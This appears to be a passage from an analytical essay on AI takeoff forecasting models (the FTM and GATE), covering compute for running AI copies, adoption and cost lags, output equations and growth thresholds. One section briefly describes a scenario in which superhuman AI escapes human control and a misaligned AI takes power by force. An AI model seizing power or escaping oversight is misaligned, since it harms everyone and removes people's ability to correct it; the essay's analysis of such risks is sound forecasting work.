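The last column uses the FTM's rule of thumb that a model needing 100 times less compute to train needs 10 times less compute to run. Which column applies depends on why the training requirement is low. If a smaller model turns out to be enough, each copy also needs less compute to run. If AI can learn from shorter problems than expected, training needs less compute but running a copy needs the same amount, and chips can run short.

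In the middle column, a tenth of the cluster could run one AI copy for each of the 27,000 software researchers only if training took at least 3e28 FLOP. Davidson warns that if training takes less than 1e28 FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. Hardware research employs ten times as many people in the FTM, and the *Takeoff speeds report* tentatively says that a lack of chips holds it back only if training takes less than 1e31 FLOP. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers one for one would require a training run of about 4e32 FLOP if only the training cluster ran the copies, or 4e31 FLOP if the world had ten times as many chips as that cluster.

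That range includes the 2e32 FLOP that the later rerun of the FTM assumed for full automation. Anyone who assumes a requirement this low should report "readily perform" and "readily automate" separately. The shortage may also be worse at the start of takeoff than at the end. With a gap of 3 OOMs, AI reaches 20 percent at 2e29 FLOP, and the same cluster calculation gives about 60 million copies to replace some 700 million workers. At 2e32 FLOP, it gives 1.9 billion copies for 3.5 billion workers. Accounting for the number of copies would then delay the 20 percent date more than the full automation date, which would shorten takeoff. Chips outside the training cluster would reduce both shortages and might eliminate them.

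The *Takeoff speeds report* in one place gives 1e17 FLOP per second as the compute needed to run an AI that can do every task, while Davidson's summary uses 1e16. This input needs to be checked before any such model run, because the higher figure allows a tenth as many copies of the AI on the same compute.

Developers may also use surplus chips to let a weaker AI think for longer, instead of running more copies. In one of Davidson's illustrations, they stop at a training run of 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of what full automation needs. Compute that could have run 100 billion fully capable AIs then produces the output of only a billion. AI can do the tasks sooner, but each unit of work takes more compute, so the number of chips can limit how much work AI does even when training requirements are high. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that developers will almost certainly make this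 trade and that the model should include it. *GATE* also tracks the compute for training and running AI, and the set of tasks AI can perform.

Events in 2025 showed that compute for running AI can be scarce long before full automation. In March, OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because demand was overwhelming its chips. In July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, partly because some people were running its coding tool around the clock. Neither case directly tests the FTM, because both companies were rationing services sold at a flat monthly price, and a higher price would also have cut demand. But both are evidence against assuming that chips will be plentiful if full automation needs only a little more training than today's systems. The *Takeoff speeds report* also notes that demand for chips could push their price back up once AI adds trillions of dollars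 to the economy.

### How lags change takeoff time

Suppose that chips are plentiful and firms still take years to adopt AI. The lag for a task is the time between the date AI can readily automate it and the date firms use AI for it. Subtracting the two dates in use gives a simple rule:

takeoff in use = takeoff in capability + lag at the end − lag at the start

In the ten-task example, suppose the lag for task i is 6 − i/2 years. Firms then take 5 years to start using AI for task 2 but only 1 year for task 10, perhaps because they have learned how to reorganise or because later AI needs less help.

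| Task | AI can do it | Lag (years) | Firms use AI for it | Deployed share by count | Deployed share by pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 1 | 5.5 | year 6.5 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | year 2 | 5 | year 7 | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | year 4 | 4 | year 8 | 40% | 23% |
| 6 | year 6 | 3 | year 9 | 60% | 42% |
| 8 | year 8 | 2 | year 10 | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | year 10 | 1 | year 11 | 100% | 100% |

Takeoff in use starts and ends later than takeoff in capability, but it is shorter. By count, the deployed share reaches 20 percent in year 7 and 100 percent in year 11, so takeoff in use lasts 8 + 1 − 5 = 4 years, half as long as takeoff in capability. By pay, it lasts three years instead of six.

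A lag of five years for every task would delay both dates by five years and leave takeoff at eight years. If the lag instead grew from two years for task 2 to six years for task 10, takeoff measured by use would last twelve years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the lag changes from task to task, not just its average.

The rule also assumes that firms adopt AI for tasks in the order in which AI learns them. Suppose regulators keep AI out of task 2 for 12 years, so firms start using AI for it in year 14, after all the other tasks. Putting tasks 2 and 10 into the rule then gives a takeoff of minus three years, which is meaningless for a share that rises from 20 to 100 percent. Sorting the tasks by date of use fixes this. Tasks 1 and 3 bring the deployed share to 20 percent in year 7.5, task 2 brings it to 100 percent in year 14, and takeoff lasts six and a half years.

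A single holdout can stretch the result this far because the endpoint is 100 percent. People may keep doing some tasks indefinitely because customers prefer a human, so a deployed share is easier to work with if the endpoint is 90 percent. In the original example, the share rises from 20 to 90 percent in seven years if it measures capability and in three and a half years if it measures use.

The lag between AI being able to do a task and being used for it should be measured from the date AI can *readily* automate the task. "Readily" already allows up to a year for changes to the workflow, so measuring the lag from the first laboratory demonstration counts some of that delay twice.

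### Will lags shrink or grow?

Davidson thinks takeoff will probably be slower when measured by what AI is used for than by what it can do. Caution, regulation and equipment shortages could hold back AI that can already do the work, and if these obstacles take decades to wear away, the transition will take decades too. Competition might shorten the delays in fields that governments or firms consider strategically important.

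He makes one large exception for AI well above human ability, which might speed up its own deployment or take it out of human control altogether. Most of its impact could then arrive at once. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case, in which regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) takes power by force. In that case, the lag is very long at the start and close to zero at the end.

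This leads Davidson to a mixed measure, which starts when AI *actually* adds $10 trillion a year to the economy and ends when AI *could* kill everyone. He expects this interval to be many years shorter than the FTM implies, and possibly negative. It equals the length of takeoff in capability minus the initial lag in adoption. In the ten-task example, firms use AI for 20 percent of tasks in year 7 and AI can do all of them in year 10, so the interval is three years. If the initial lag were nine years instead of five, AI would be able to do all the tasks a year before firms used it for 20 percent of them. The interval matters to anyone who plans to respond to dangerous AI once its economic effects are visible, because it can be short even when takeoff in capability is long.

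Some historical evidence suggests that adoption lags shrink over time. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster. Generative AI continued the pattern. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40 percent of working-age Americans used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach 20 percent, and personal computers took three.

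But workers can start using a tool well before it replaces any labour. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots were already common in these workplaces, and users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours worked, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. A modeller who estimates the lag from surveys of who has tried AI will therefore set the date when the deployed share reaches 20 percent much too early.

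These studies provide more evidence about the lag at the start than the lag at the end, but takeoff in use depends equally on both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed at which people and institutions change limits how fast AI spreads. If so, better AI would do little to shorten the lags. But people had to redesign work around past technologies, whereas an AI that can do every cognitive task can also do the redesigning. That helps least where the delay comes from a law or from customers who want to deal with a person. It seems reasonable to expect shorter lags for most office work but long ones for regulated work, so a few tasks may determine the date of full deployment.

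### Adding a test of profitability

Between having enough chips and using them lies the question of cost. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows how much a profitability test can shrink the share. Acemoglu starts from the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that AI could affect about 19.9 percent of the US economy's tasks, weighted by economic value. He then asks how much of this firms would find worth automating within ten years. His answer comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would pay for only 23 percent of the wages that go to computer-vision tasks:

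0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent

The same economy therefore has an automation share of about 20 percent or under 5, depending on whether firms must find AI worth buying.

The 23 percent is the weak point because it comes from systems that interpret images, which firms often have to build and train for one particular task, while a general chatbot's cost is spread over many tasks and customers. It also reflects costs at the time of the study. Both are reasons the share could be higher, but *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* supports a lower one. Its figure of 11 percent for individual firms would reduce Acemoglu's share to about 2.2 percent, although it too covers only computer vision. In a 2024 reply, *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for its inputs more optimistically. Their median estimate of the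 productivity gain was about ten times his.

Acemoglu could use a fixed percentage because he was estimating the effects of one decade, but a fixed percentage does not work in a takeoff model. If only 23 percent of the tasks AI can do were ever profitable to automate, the share of tasks automated in the ten-task example would reach 20 percent in year 9, when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, and would never rise above 23 percent.

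It makes more sense to turn cost into another lag. If AI first does a task at several times the cost of a person, the wait until it breaks even is

cost lag = halving time of AI's cost × log₂(first cost of AI ÷ cost of a person)

If an AI initially costs eight times as much as a person to do a task, and its cost halves every year, it matches the human cost after three years. If AI initially costs four times as much as a person for task 2 and eight times as much for task 10, the lags are two and three years, so takeoff lasts nine years instead of eight. This lag should account only for the price of running the AI, which "readily perform" leaves out.

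### Research that has to wait for AI

The lag rule assumes that the dates when AI becomes able to do each task are fixed. That assumption holds if only the definition of "automated" changes. But if AI researchers are also slow to adopt AI, those dates move later, because AI speeds up research only when researchers use it.

The feedback rule from earlier sections shows the size of this effect. Under this rule, each new task takes one year multiplied by the pay-weighted fraction of research that people still do, but that fraction now falls only when researchers start using AI for a task. The wider economy keeps the lags of 6 − i/2 years in every row.

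| When AI research starts using AI | AI can do every task | Takeoff in capability | Takeoff in use, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | year 6.8 | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| After one year | year 7.9 | 5.9 years | 1.9 years |
| With the same lags as the economy | year 9.3 | 7.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Never | year 10 | 8 years | 4 years |

A one-year delay in research postpones full automation by about 1.1 years. In the first row, AI learns the later tasks so fast that firms adopt them out of order. Task 7 comes into use last, so takeoff measured by use lasts 1.3 years instead of the 0.8 years the simple rule would give.

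In the FTM with Davidson's best-guess inputs, automation cut takeoff from about 12 years to 5, so delays in using AI could add at most about seven years to capability takeoff.

The spending at wake-up might be set off by revenue, which requires customers, or by an impressive demonstration, which requires only capability. In the ten-task example, wake-up would stay in year 2 if demonstrations were enough, but would move to year 7 if investors waited until firms used AI for 6 percent of work, weighted by pay. The choice of trigger is an assumption about how investors behave, so changing it means refitting the model.

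Lags will probably be shorter in AI research than elsewhere. Davidson points out that neither AI research nor chip production deals directly with the public, so both face fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* adds that AI research is close to purely cognitive work, needs little robotics, and takes place in the industry with the most skill and incentive to remove the remaining obstacles. Early data on use are consistent with this. When Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude by occupation in early 2025, computing and mathematical work accounted for 37 percent of them, although only about 3 percent of American workers hold such jobs. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the gap is probably smaller for AI use as a whole.

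Even if lags are short in software, they may be longer in hardware. Researchers can run a better algorithm on existing chips at once, but a factory has to make a better chip before anyone can use it. Davidson thinks AI might even become able to do every cognitive task before earlier systems have had much effect on hardware. People also need time to move from tasks AI has taken over to tasks it has not, but the FTM assumes they move instantly. Partly for these reasons, Davidson expects takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than it does in the simulations, setting aside the possibility of a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

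Even a short lag matters if progress feeds on itself very quickly. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that narrowing the effective FLOP gap, which is how Davidson allows for some delays, can misrepresent the path of takeoff even when it gets the length right. Suppose software takes 12 months to double in efficiency, and each further doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Without a lag, software doubles 20 times in 59 months, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings by month 60. If researchers need one month to put each improvement to use, 20 doublings take 79 months and the pace never exceeds one doubling a month, a limit that a narrower gap cannot reproduce. A modeller who expects growth to accelerate like this should put the lag into the research equations and say whether it shrinks towards zero as AI improves.

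## Recalculating the year growth accelerates

Relabelling the share of tasks automated does not change the year world output growth accelerates, because growth is not itself a share of tasks. If a simulated economy grows by 20 percent in some year, it does so whether the modeller reports that AI can do 40 percent of tasks by count or 23 percent by pay. The year changes only if the modeller refits the model by putting the new share into the equation that calculates output or into the trigger that makes investors spend more.

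In the FTM, using the wrong share of tasks automated in the output equation also shifts the dates at which AI learns to do tasks. Spending on training runs in the model grows with the economy, so if output growth rises from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run also grows 4 percentage points faster. An inflated share therefore makes growth accelerate too early, which then makes AI learn the remaining tasks too early.

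### Deriving the bounds on output

Davidson's range for the effect of automation, from 1/(1 − f) to 1/(1 − f)^3, comes from a standard equation in growth economics. Suppose people divide their time evenly among many tasks. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function then combines the tasks into output:

output = (average over all tasks of (amount done)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is negative in both the FTM and GATE, so the tasks complement each other and the scarce ones limit output. Initially, people do one unit of each task, and output is 1.

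When AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, and the amount done of each rises to 1/(1 − f). If AI does the same amount of each automated task, output also rises to 1/(1 − f). This lower bound does not depend on ρ.

To keep pace, AI has to do slightly more than replace people. With f at 20 percent, it has to do 25 percent more of each automated task than people used to. If it only matches their old output, total output rises by a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.25, assuming Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ.

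For the upper bound, suppose AI does an unlimited amount of its tasks. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so those tasks drop out of the average:

output = ((1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent is 3 when ρ is −0.5 and about 2.5 at GATE's default of −0.65. It falls towards 1 as the tasks become stronger complements.

An economy can get near the upper bound without unlimited AI. If AI does half the tasks, and does ten times as much of each as people do of theirs, output rises by a factor of 4.6. At a hundred times as much, the factor is 6.6, out of a maximum of 8, and spending on the automated half falls from 50 percent of the total to about 9 percent. Davidson makes the same point in answer to a reader's question, saying that a task matters less to production once AI does far more of it. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the remaining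 tasks weak links. In their version, if every task but one were unlimited, output would equal the amount done of the one limited task.

Both bounds assume that displaced people find other work. If they leave the labour force instead, the lower bound is 1, meaning no gain, and the exponent in the upper bound drops from 3 to 2. *GATE* gives an example with ρ at −0.5 in which a third of tasks become unlimited and nobody moves to other work, so output rises by a factor of 2.25. If people could move, it would rise by a factor of 3.4.

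### Which share belongs in the equation

The derivation gave every task the same amount of labour, but real tasks use different amounts. When AI takes over task 1 in the ten-task example, it frees 3 percent of labour, measured by pay, rather than 10 percent. The remaining tasks then get 1/0.97 times as much labour as before, so calculating the lower bound requires the pay-weighted share.

The upper bound does too. To fit the CES function to an economy with unequal tasks, the modeller weights each task so that the function reproduces base-year spending on it. The algebra is then the same as before, except that f is now the automated tasks' share of base-year pay.

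In year 2 of the example, AI can do 20 percent of tasks by count, and putting 0.20 into the formula gives a boost of 1.25 to 1.95. Weighted by pay, the share is 8 percent and the boost is 1.09 to 1.28, which barely overlaps the first range. Using a count causes no error in the FTM or GATE as they stand, because both give every task equal weight in production. The error arises when someone takes a count of real tasks from a benchmark or an occupational database and enters it as f.

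The share must also include only tasks for which firms are using AI, since AI frees no labour until firms adopt it. The FTM can use capability in its output equation only because it assumes that firms adopt AI immediately. Davidson says this assumption strongly suggests that the model's growth rates are too high.

### A growth rule for the ten tasks

The example can now have a growth date. Take the lower bound and add background growth of 3 percent a year, the FTM's rate without automation:

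output in year t = 1.03^t ÷ (1 − f in year t)

growth in year t = 1.03 × (1 − f in year t − 1) ÷ (1 − f in year t) − 1

The last column below uses the lags from the previous section, so firms start using AI for task 1 in year 6.5 and for task 10 in year 11.

| Year | Growth if f is capability by count | Growth if f is capability by pay | Growth if f is use by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
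| 2 | 15.9% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 20.2% | 13.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 16.6% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 28.8% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 37.3% | 27.1% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 54.5% | 42.4% | 23.1% |
| 9 | 106.0% | 75.1% | 36.7% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | 75.7% |

Growth first passes 20 percent in year 4 if the modeller enters counted capability, and in year 8 if the modeller enters pay-weighted use. Weighting tasks by pay instead of counting them accounts for two of the four years between these results, and measuring use instead of capability accounts for the other two. If the lags are right, output follows the last column, pay-weighted use, and a modeller who reports year 4 is wrong about when growth accelerates.

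The rule also implies that growth depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining work, and hardly at all on how much it has already taken over. Growth reaches 5 percent if AI takes over about 2 percent of the remaining human work in a year, 20 percent if it takes over about 14 percent, and 30 percent if it takes over about 21 percent. If automation stopped at a share of 50 percent, growth would fall back to 3 percent, although output would stay twice as high as it would have been without automation. A claim such as "growth passes 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how fast that share is rising.

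Where output lies between the bounds matters about as much as the definition. At the upper bound, AI needs to take over only 5 percent of the remaining work in a year to push growth past 20 percent, so the three dates become year 1, year 2 and year 7. The lower bound is the better default for the early years, when firms have just enough AI to replace people, but it is too low once chips can run many more copies of the AI than there were workers.

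### Where the formula breaks down

In year 10, AI can do every task, so 1 − f is zero and the formula divides by zero. It is unreliable well before that. In year 9, when only task 10 is left, the formula gives a boost between 5 and 125 if f is measured by pay, or between 10 and 1,000 if f is measured by count. Both ranges are too wide to be much use for forecasting.

The formula fails because its only bottleneck is the work that people still do. Once that work is automated, output depends on how many copies of the AI the world's chips can run and how much equipment they have to use. Davidson's simple formula leaves out equipment, but the FTM assigns a fixed fraction of tasks to machines, which puts a ceiling on output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would raise world output only about sixfold if the capital stock stayed the same, though he calls the guess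 wild. Hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. Software research is limited by computing power for experiments instead of by machines.

Such a ceiling follows from the same algebra. If capital has weight k in a CES function and the labour term becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of k^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5 this is 1/k², so a ceiling of 6 corresponds to a capital weight of about 0.41. Adding capital with this weight to the example, and letting it grow at the background rate, lowers growth in year 8 from 23.1 percent to 14.0 percent. With pay-weighted use, growth then barely reaches 20 percent in year 9, instead of passing it in year 8. In the final year, output no longer becomes infinite but rises by a factor of about 3.5 as it reaches the ceiling.

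Leaving out capital also explains why two of Davidson's figures differ. The lower bound implies that automating 20 percent of tasks adds 25 percent to output, or $25 trillion in a $100 trillion economy, but his rough estimate elsewhere is $10 trillion. Only about half of output goes to labour. In the simplest model with that split, output rises with the square root of labour, so 25 percent more labour adds about 12 percent to output, or $12 trillion, which is close to his estimate.

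Capital can also grow. If the stock of machines doubles, the ceiling doubles too, so the ceiling rises as fast as an automated economy can add to that stock. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* studies this with a toy case in which investors divert part of the economy's output into factories where robots build more robots and more factories. The faster this sector can reproduce itself, the shorter the transition.

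A technical note by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, uses the amount of output that a dollar of machinery produces each year. In an economy where machines do everything, the usual growth equation is

growth = fraction of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − depreciation

In the note's example, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year. With 30 percent of output invested and GATE's depreciation rate of 6.5 percent, output would grow 8.5 percent a year. Growth of 20 percent would require investing 53 percent of output. According to the note, land, energy or materials may also limit growth.

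Full automation therefore does not guarantee growth above 20 percent, and an economy may grow faster while it is automating than afterwards. *Hardware and software* (2024), which fits a growth model to American data from 1968 to 2019, predicts that full automation would raise the growth rate by an order of magnitude, which would mean about 30 percent. In the simple equation above, with 30 percent of output invested, that would require a dollar of machinery to produce about $1.20 a year. Better technology might make machinery this productive, but that is an additional assumption that does not follow from any definition of the automation share.

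### How GATE gets from compute to growth

GATE calculates the share of tasks AI can do from a simpler curve than the FTM's. The share stays at 10 percent until effective compute reaches a starting level, C₀. From there it rises in a straight line, with compute on a logarithmic scale, until it reaches 100 percent at T:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

By default, T is 3.2e36 FLOP. The user sets C₀ indirectly, through a "FLOP gap fraction" that defaults to 0.55. The largest training run at the start of 2025, which *GATE* puts at 5e25 FLOP, is 10.8 OOMs below T. Automation beyond the first 10 percent takes up the last 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 OOMs, so C₀ is about 3.6e30 FLOP.

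A user who wants to match the FTM has three things to watch:

1. The equation measures the gap from the point where the share leaves 10 percent, but the appendix that justifies the default measures it from 20 percent. If the equation is right, the share reaches 20 percent at 1.7e31 FLOP and the effective FLOP gap is 5.3 OOMs.
2. GATE sets software efficiency to 1 in 2025, so it counts FLOP at 2025 algorithms, where the FTM uses 2020.
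3. GATE covers all labour, physical work included.

The initial 10 percent is also a different kind of quantity from anything in the FTM, where AI starts below 1 percent. Epoch AI chose it so that the model's spending on computing roughly matches the real economy's. Computing had risen to about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, and with GATE's production function that implies that computers do 10 percent of tasks. The figure thus includes the work of ordinary computers, for which people were no longer earning anything in 2020. To compare a GATE share with one based on 2020 pay, a modeller should take out the initial tenth:

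share of the work people still did = (GATE share − 0.1) ÷ 0.9

A GATE share of 28 percent then corresponds to 20 percent in the FTM, apart from the difference over physical work.

In GATE, developers can use a model on tasks for which its training run was too small, but the model then needs more compute to do them. If the run was a tenth of the size a task requires, the model needs a hundred times as much compute to do that task. The default limits allow a run to be about 300 times too small. Harder tasks also need more compute even when the training run was large enough, and the compute needed to run one digital worker rises by 9 orders of magnitude between the easiest task and the hardest.

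In GATE, all production tasks have equal weight and the same substitutability, with ρ at −0.65. Their combined labour enters a Cobb-Douglas function, with output proportional to labour^0.65 × capital^0.35, so output can rise without limit even if capital is fixed. With fixed capital, a sixfold rise in output takes about 16 times as much effective labour in GATE, but would take unlimited AI in the FTM. Two other features slow growth in GATE. Building up capital and chips quickly is costly, and productivity outside AI never improves, so GATE lacks the FTM's 3 percent background growth. For freed labour alone to produce 20 percent growth in GATE, AI would have to take over 24 percent of the remaining work in a year.

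The simulations reach such rates anyway, because GATE also determines how much is invested. A single imaginary planner, who knows how automation will unfold, divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise people's welfare over time. The planner anticipates the value of full automation and invests in it early. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, and contrast this with the $500 billion Stargate project.

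| Setting | Share automated in GATE | Share of the work people still did | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 30% | 22% | may exceed 20% a year |
| Defaults | 50–70% | 44–67% | over 30% a year |
| All three add-ons | 40% | 33% | 12% a year |

The three add-ons are optional settings that make the model's projections more conservative. The first lowers the return the planner sees on research, because firms capture only part of the research's value. The second makes investors believe there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stall at 30 percent. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Even with all three, growth passes 30 percent around the point of full automation.

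With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely and say they built GATE for qualitative insight. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice and suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

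### What economists object to

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Output would have to rise by that much averaged across all sectors, including mining, cleaning and housing. Benzell supposes that about a quarter of all work could be automated without new equipment, and argues that firms would have to automate practically all of it to reach that growth. Under the growth rule above, automating 14 percent of all work in one year would be enough, but only if the people replaced immediately found equally productive work. His conclusion still looks right for 2027 with that correction.

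Potlogea and Ho agree about the date but don't think it discredits the model. They added the cautious settings because the default results were too aggressive, and growth still accelerated. They argue that adding more obstacles until the results look normal risks forcing the model to produce the result somebody wanted. They also point to critics on the other side, who complain that GATE leaves out general scientific progress and the possibility that AI software could improve itself very rapidly.

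The objection most relevant to the automation share is that GATE uses a single value of ρ for every pair of tasks. Trimming a hedge and pouring a latte therefore substitute for each other exactly as well as washing hair and cutting it. Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate such a value. He advises users to choose one that makes tasks strongly complementary, because the few tasks that nothing can replace hold the economy back.

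Potlogea and Ho reply that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. This may be because automating half of all tasks at least doubles effective labour at any value of ρ, as long as displaced workers can move freely to the remaining tasks. If nobody can move, unlimited AI in half of all tasks multiplies effective labour by 2.9 at GATE's default ρ of −0.65, but by only 1.15 at −5, the strictest value the website allows. Their cautious scenario stops workers from moving but appears to leave ρ at its default. Their finding is therefore less robust than it sounds, and a better test would change both settings together.

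An economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI praised its treatment of chips and software but thought a constant ρ could make even its qualitative results fragile. AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced people complements them and makes them more valuable, but it may later become a substitute that replaces or supervises them. The reviewer also disliked the idea that an economy "accumulates" digital workers, since only the chips and algorithms last and firms switch the workers on and off as needed. Of the two criticisms, only the one about ρ could change the date when growth accelerates, and it could make that date earlier or later.

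Investment is a weaker point than either. GATE's growth in 2027 results from an investment boom in 2025 that did not happen on anything like the modeled scale. Potlogea and Ho report that reducing the return on research barely changes the initial investment, and that adding investor uncertainty still leaves it at about 15 percent of world output. They cannot explain the rest of the difference between modeled and actual investment. They take it partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out.

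Benzell would replace the planner with a savings rate that the user sets. In GATE nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. He also points out that competing laboratories duplicate each other's training runs, which a single planner never does. Dividing the training compute among five leading laboratories would leave each with 0.7 OOMs less, perhaps causing a year's delay. The economist who reviewed GATE was less sure that firms invest too little in research, because a race for monopoly profits can make them invest too much.

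Fradkin tested the curve itself by lowering the FLOP gap fraction from 55 to 40 percent, which moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and delayed full automation a little. He found it suspicious that a parameter whose value nobody knows could shift the results so much. A narrower gap delays full automation in the FTM too, so changing the gap is a poor way to represent a new definition in either model.

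The objection about physical work has the least satisfactory answer. GATE assumes that software running on chips can perfectly substitute for a person in every task, but Epoch AI concedes that many tasks would also need robots. Benzell thinks full automation would require replacing most of today's equipment, which could be slow even if the AI were ready. Until GATE accounts for the need for robots and new equipment, its growth dates are more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting the year growth accelerates.

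### Choosing what counts as acceleration

Even with the output path settled, "the year growth accelerates" depends on a threshold. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures from 5 to 20 percent growth, while Davidson's summary mentions 5 to 30 percent as one option. Potlogea and Ho reserve the word "explosive" for growth above 30 percent. The growth rule gives these dates for the example:

| Share entered in the rule | First year above 5% | First year above 20% | First year above 30% |
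|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by count | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Capability by pay | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Use by pay | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Takeoff, measured as the time growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent, lasts three years, five years and one year respectively. The last is the shortest because firms in this example start using several years of unused capability at once. Takeoff would last longer if later tasks had longer lags.

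Doubling times are another way to express growth rates. An economy growing at 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, one growing at 20 percent doubles in 3.8 years, and one growing at 30 percent doubles in 2.6 years. Davidson reports the median doubling time of world output in his Monte Carlo runs at different times before AI can readily automate everything. The last column below converts his figures into yearly growth.

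| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output (years) | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 169% |

Interpolation between these rows puts growth above 5 percent about eight years before full automation, above 20 percent about three years before, and above 30 percent about two years before. Growth therefore takes roughly five years to rise from 5 to 20 percent and about one more to reach 30. In the same runs, the median time from a 20 percent automation share to full automation is 2.9 years, so growth seems to begin accelerating while the share is still well below 20 percent. These comparisons of medians are rough, and the missing lags affect all of them.

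In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another definition, which calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. This definition doesn't require choosing a growth rate, and a single good year affects it less. With counted capability, output in the example completes its first four-year doubling in year 5 and its first one-year doubling in year 9. With pay-weighted use, the dates are years 10 and 11. Takeoff counts as slow in both cases, though only narrowly in the second. But the one-year doublings come when AI has taken over nearly all the work, where the simple rule is least reliable, so applying this test requires a model that includes capital.

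The acceleration may also appear later in official statistics than in the model. Benzell and Fradkin note that output measures capture improvements in digital services poorly, so a service that becomes far better at the same price may add little to recorded growth. Firms also spend years reorganising around a new technology, which uses labour long before the results show up in output. A forecaster who expects to be judged on published figures should allow for both delays when naming a year.

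## Placing today's AI systems on the model's scale

An FTM forecast depends on how much AI can already do. Davidson used the present-day share to filter his Monte Carlo draws, rejecting those in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of R&D. The later rerun of the FTM instead started from an assumed share in late 2024 and worked forward to the compute that full automation would need. In both cases, measuring the share under one definition and entering it under another changes the forecast.

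### Which draws the filter removes

On the curve in the FTM's code, the distance from 1 percent to full automation is 1.47 times the effective FLOP gap, measured in OOMs. A draw therefore passes the 1 percent limit only if

gap ≤ OOMs between the largest training run and full automation ÷ 1.47

The largest run in Davidson's summary used 3e24 FLOP. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, that requirement is 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher, and any gap up to 7.8 OOMs passes the filter. (Davidson gives a slightly tighter limit of 7.5.) He considers gaps of 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, so the filter removes almost nothing at 1e36 FLOP. It matters much more for draws in which full automation takes less compute.

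| Most that AI could already automate | Largest gap allowed if full automation takes 1e36 FLOP | Largest gap allowed if it takes 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs |
| 5% | 8.5 OOMs | 4.8 OOMs |
| 10% | 9.5 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs |
| 20% | 11.5 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs |

Suppose a user redefines the share so that it is three times as large for weak AI. The limit should then rise from 1 percent to 3 percent, because the user has learned nothing new about AI. Leaving it at 1 percent is equivalent to a limit of a third of a percent under the old definition, but this mistake matters little because it lowers the largest allowed gap by less than 0.1 OOMs. The opposite mistake matters more. If the user keeps a stricter definition but raises the limit to match a published figure of 10 percent that uses a generous one, the filter allows gaps a full OOM wider.

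The filter removes only draws that make present-day AI too capable. A modeller working in late 2026 also needs to remove draws that make it not capable enough. The later rerun put the best systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 FLOP. If effective compute has kept growing 12-fold a year, the largest runs are now around 1e29. Davidson's best-guess curve starts at 1e30, so it implies that today's AI can automate nothing. His requirements for research are somewhat lower, but they would have to be more than ten times lower for today's AI to automate any of it. Anyone who accepts that AI automates a positive share of AI research today therefore has to move the 2023 curve, and how far depends on which share they accept.

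### What the published figures count

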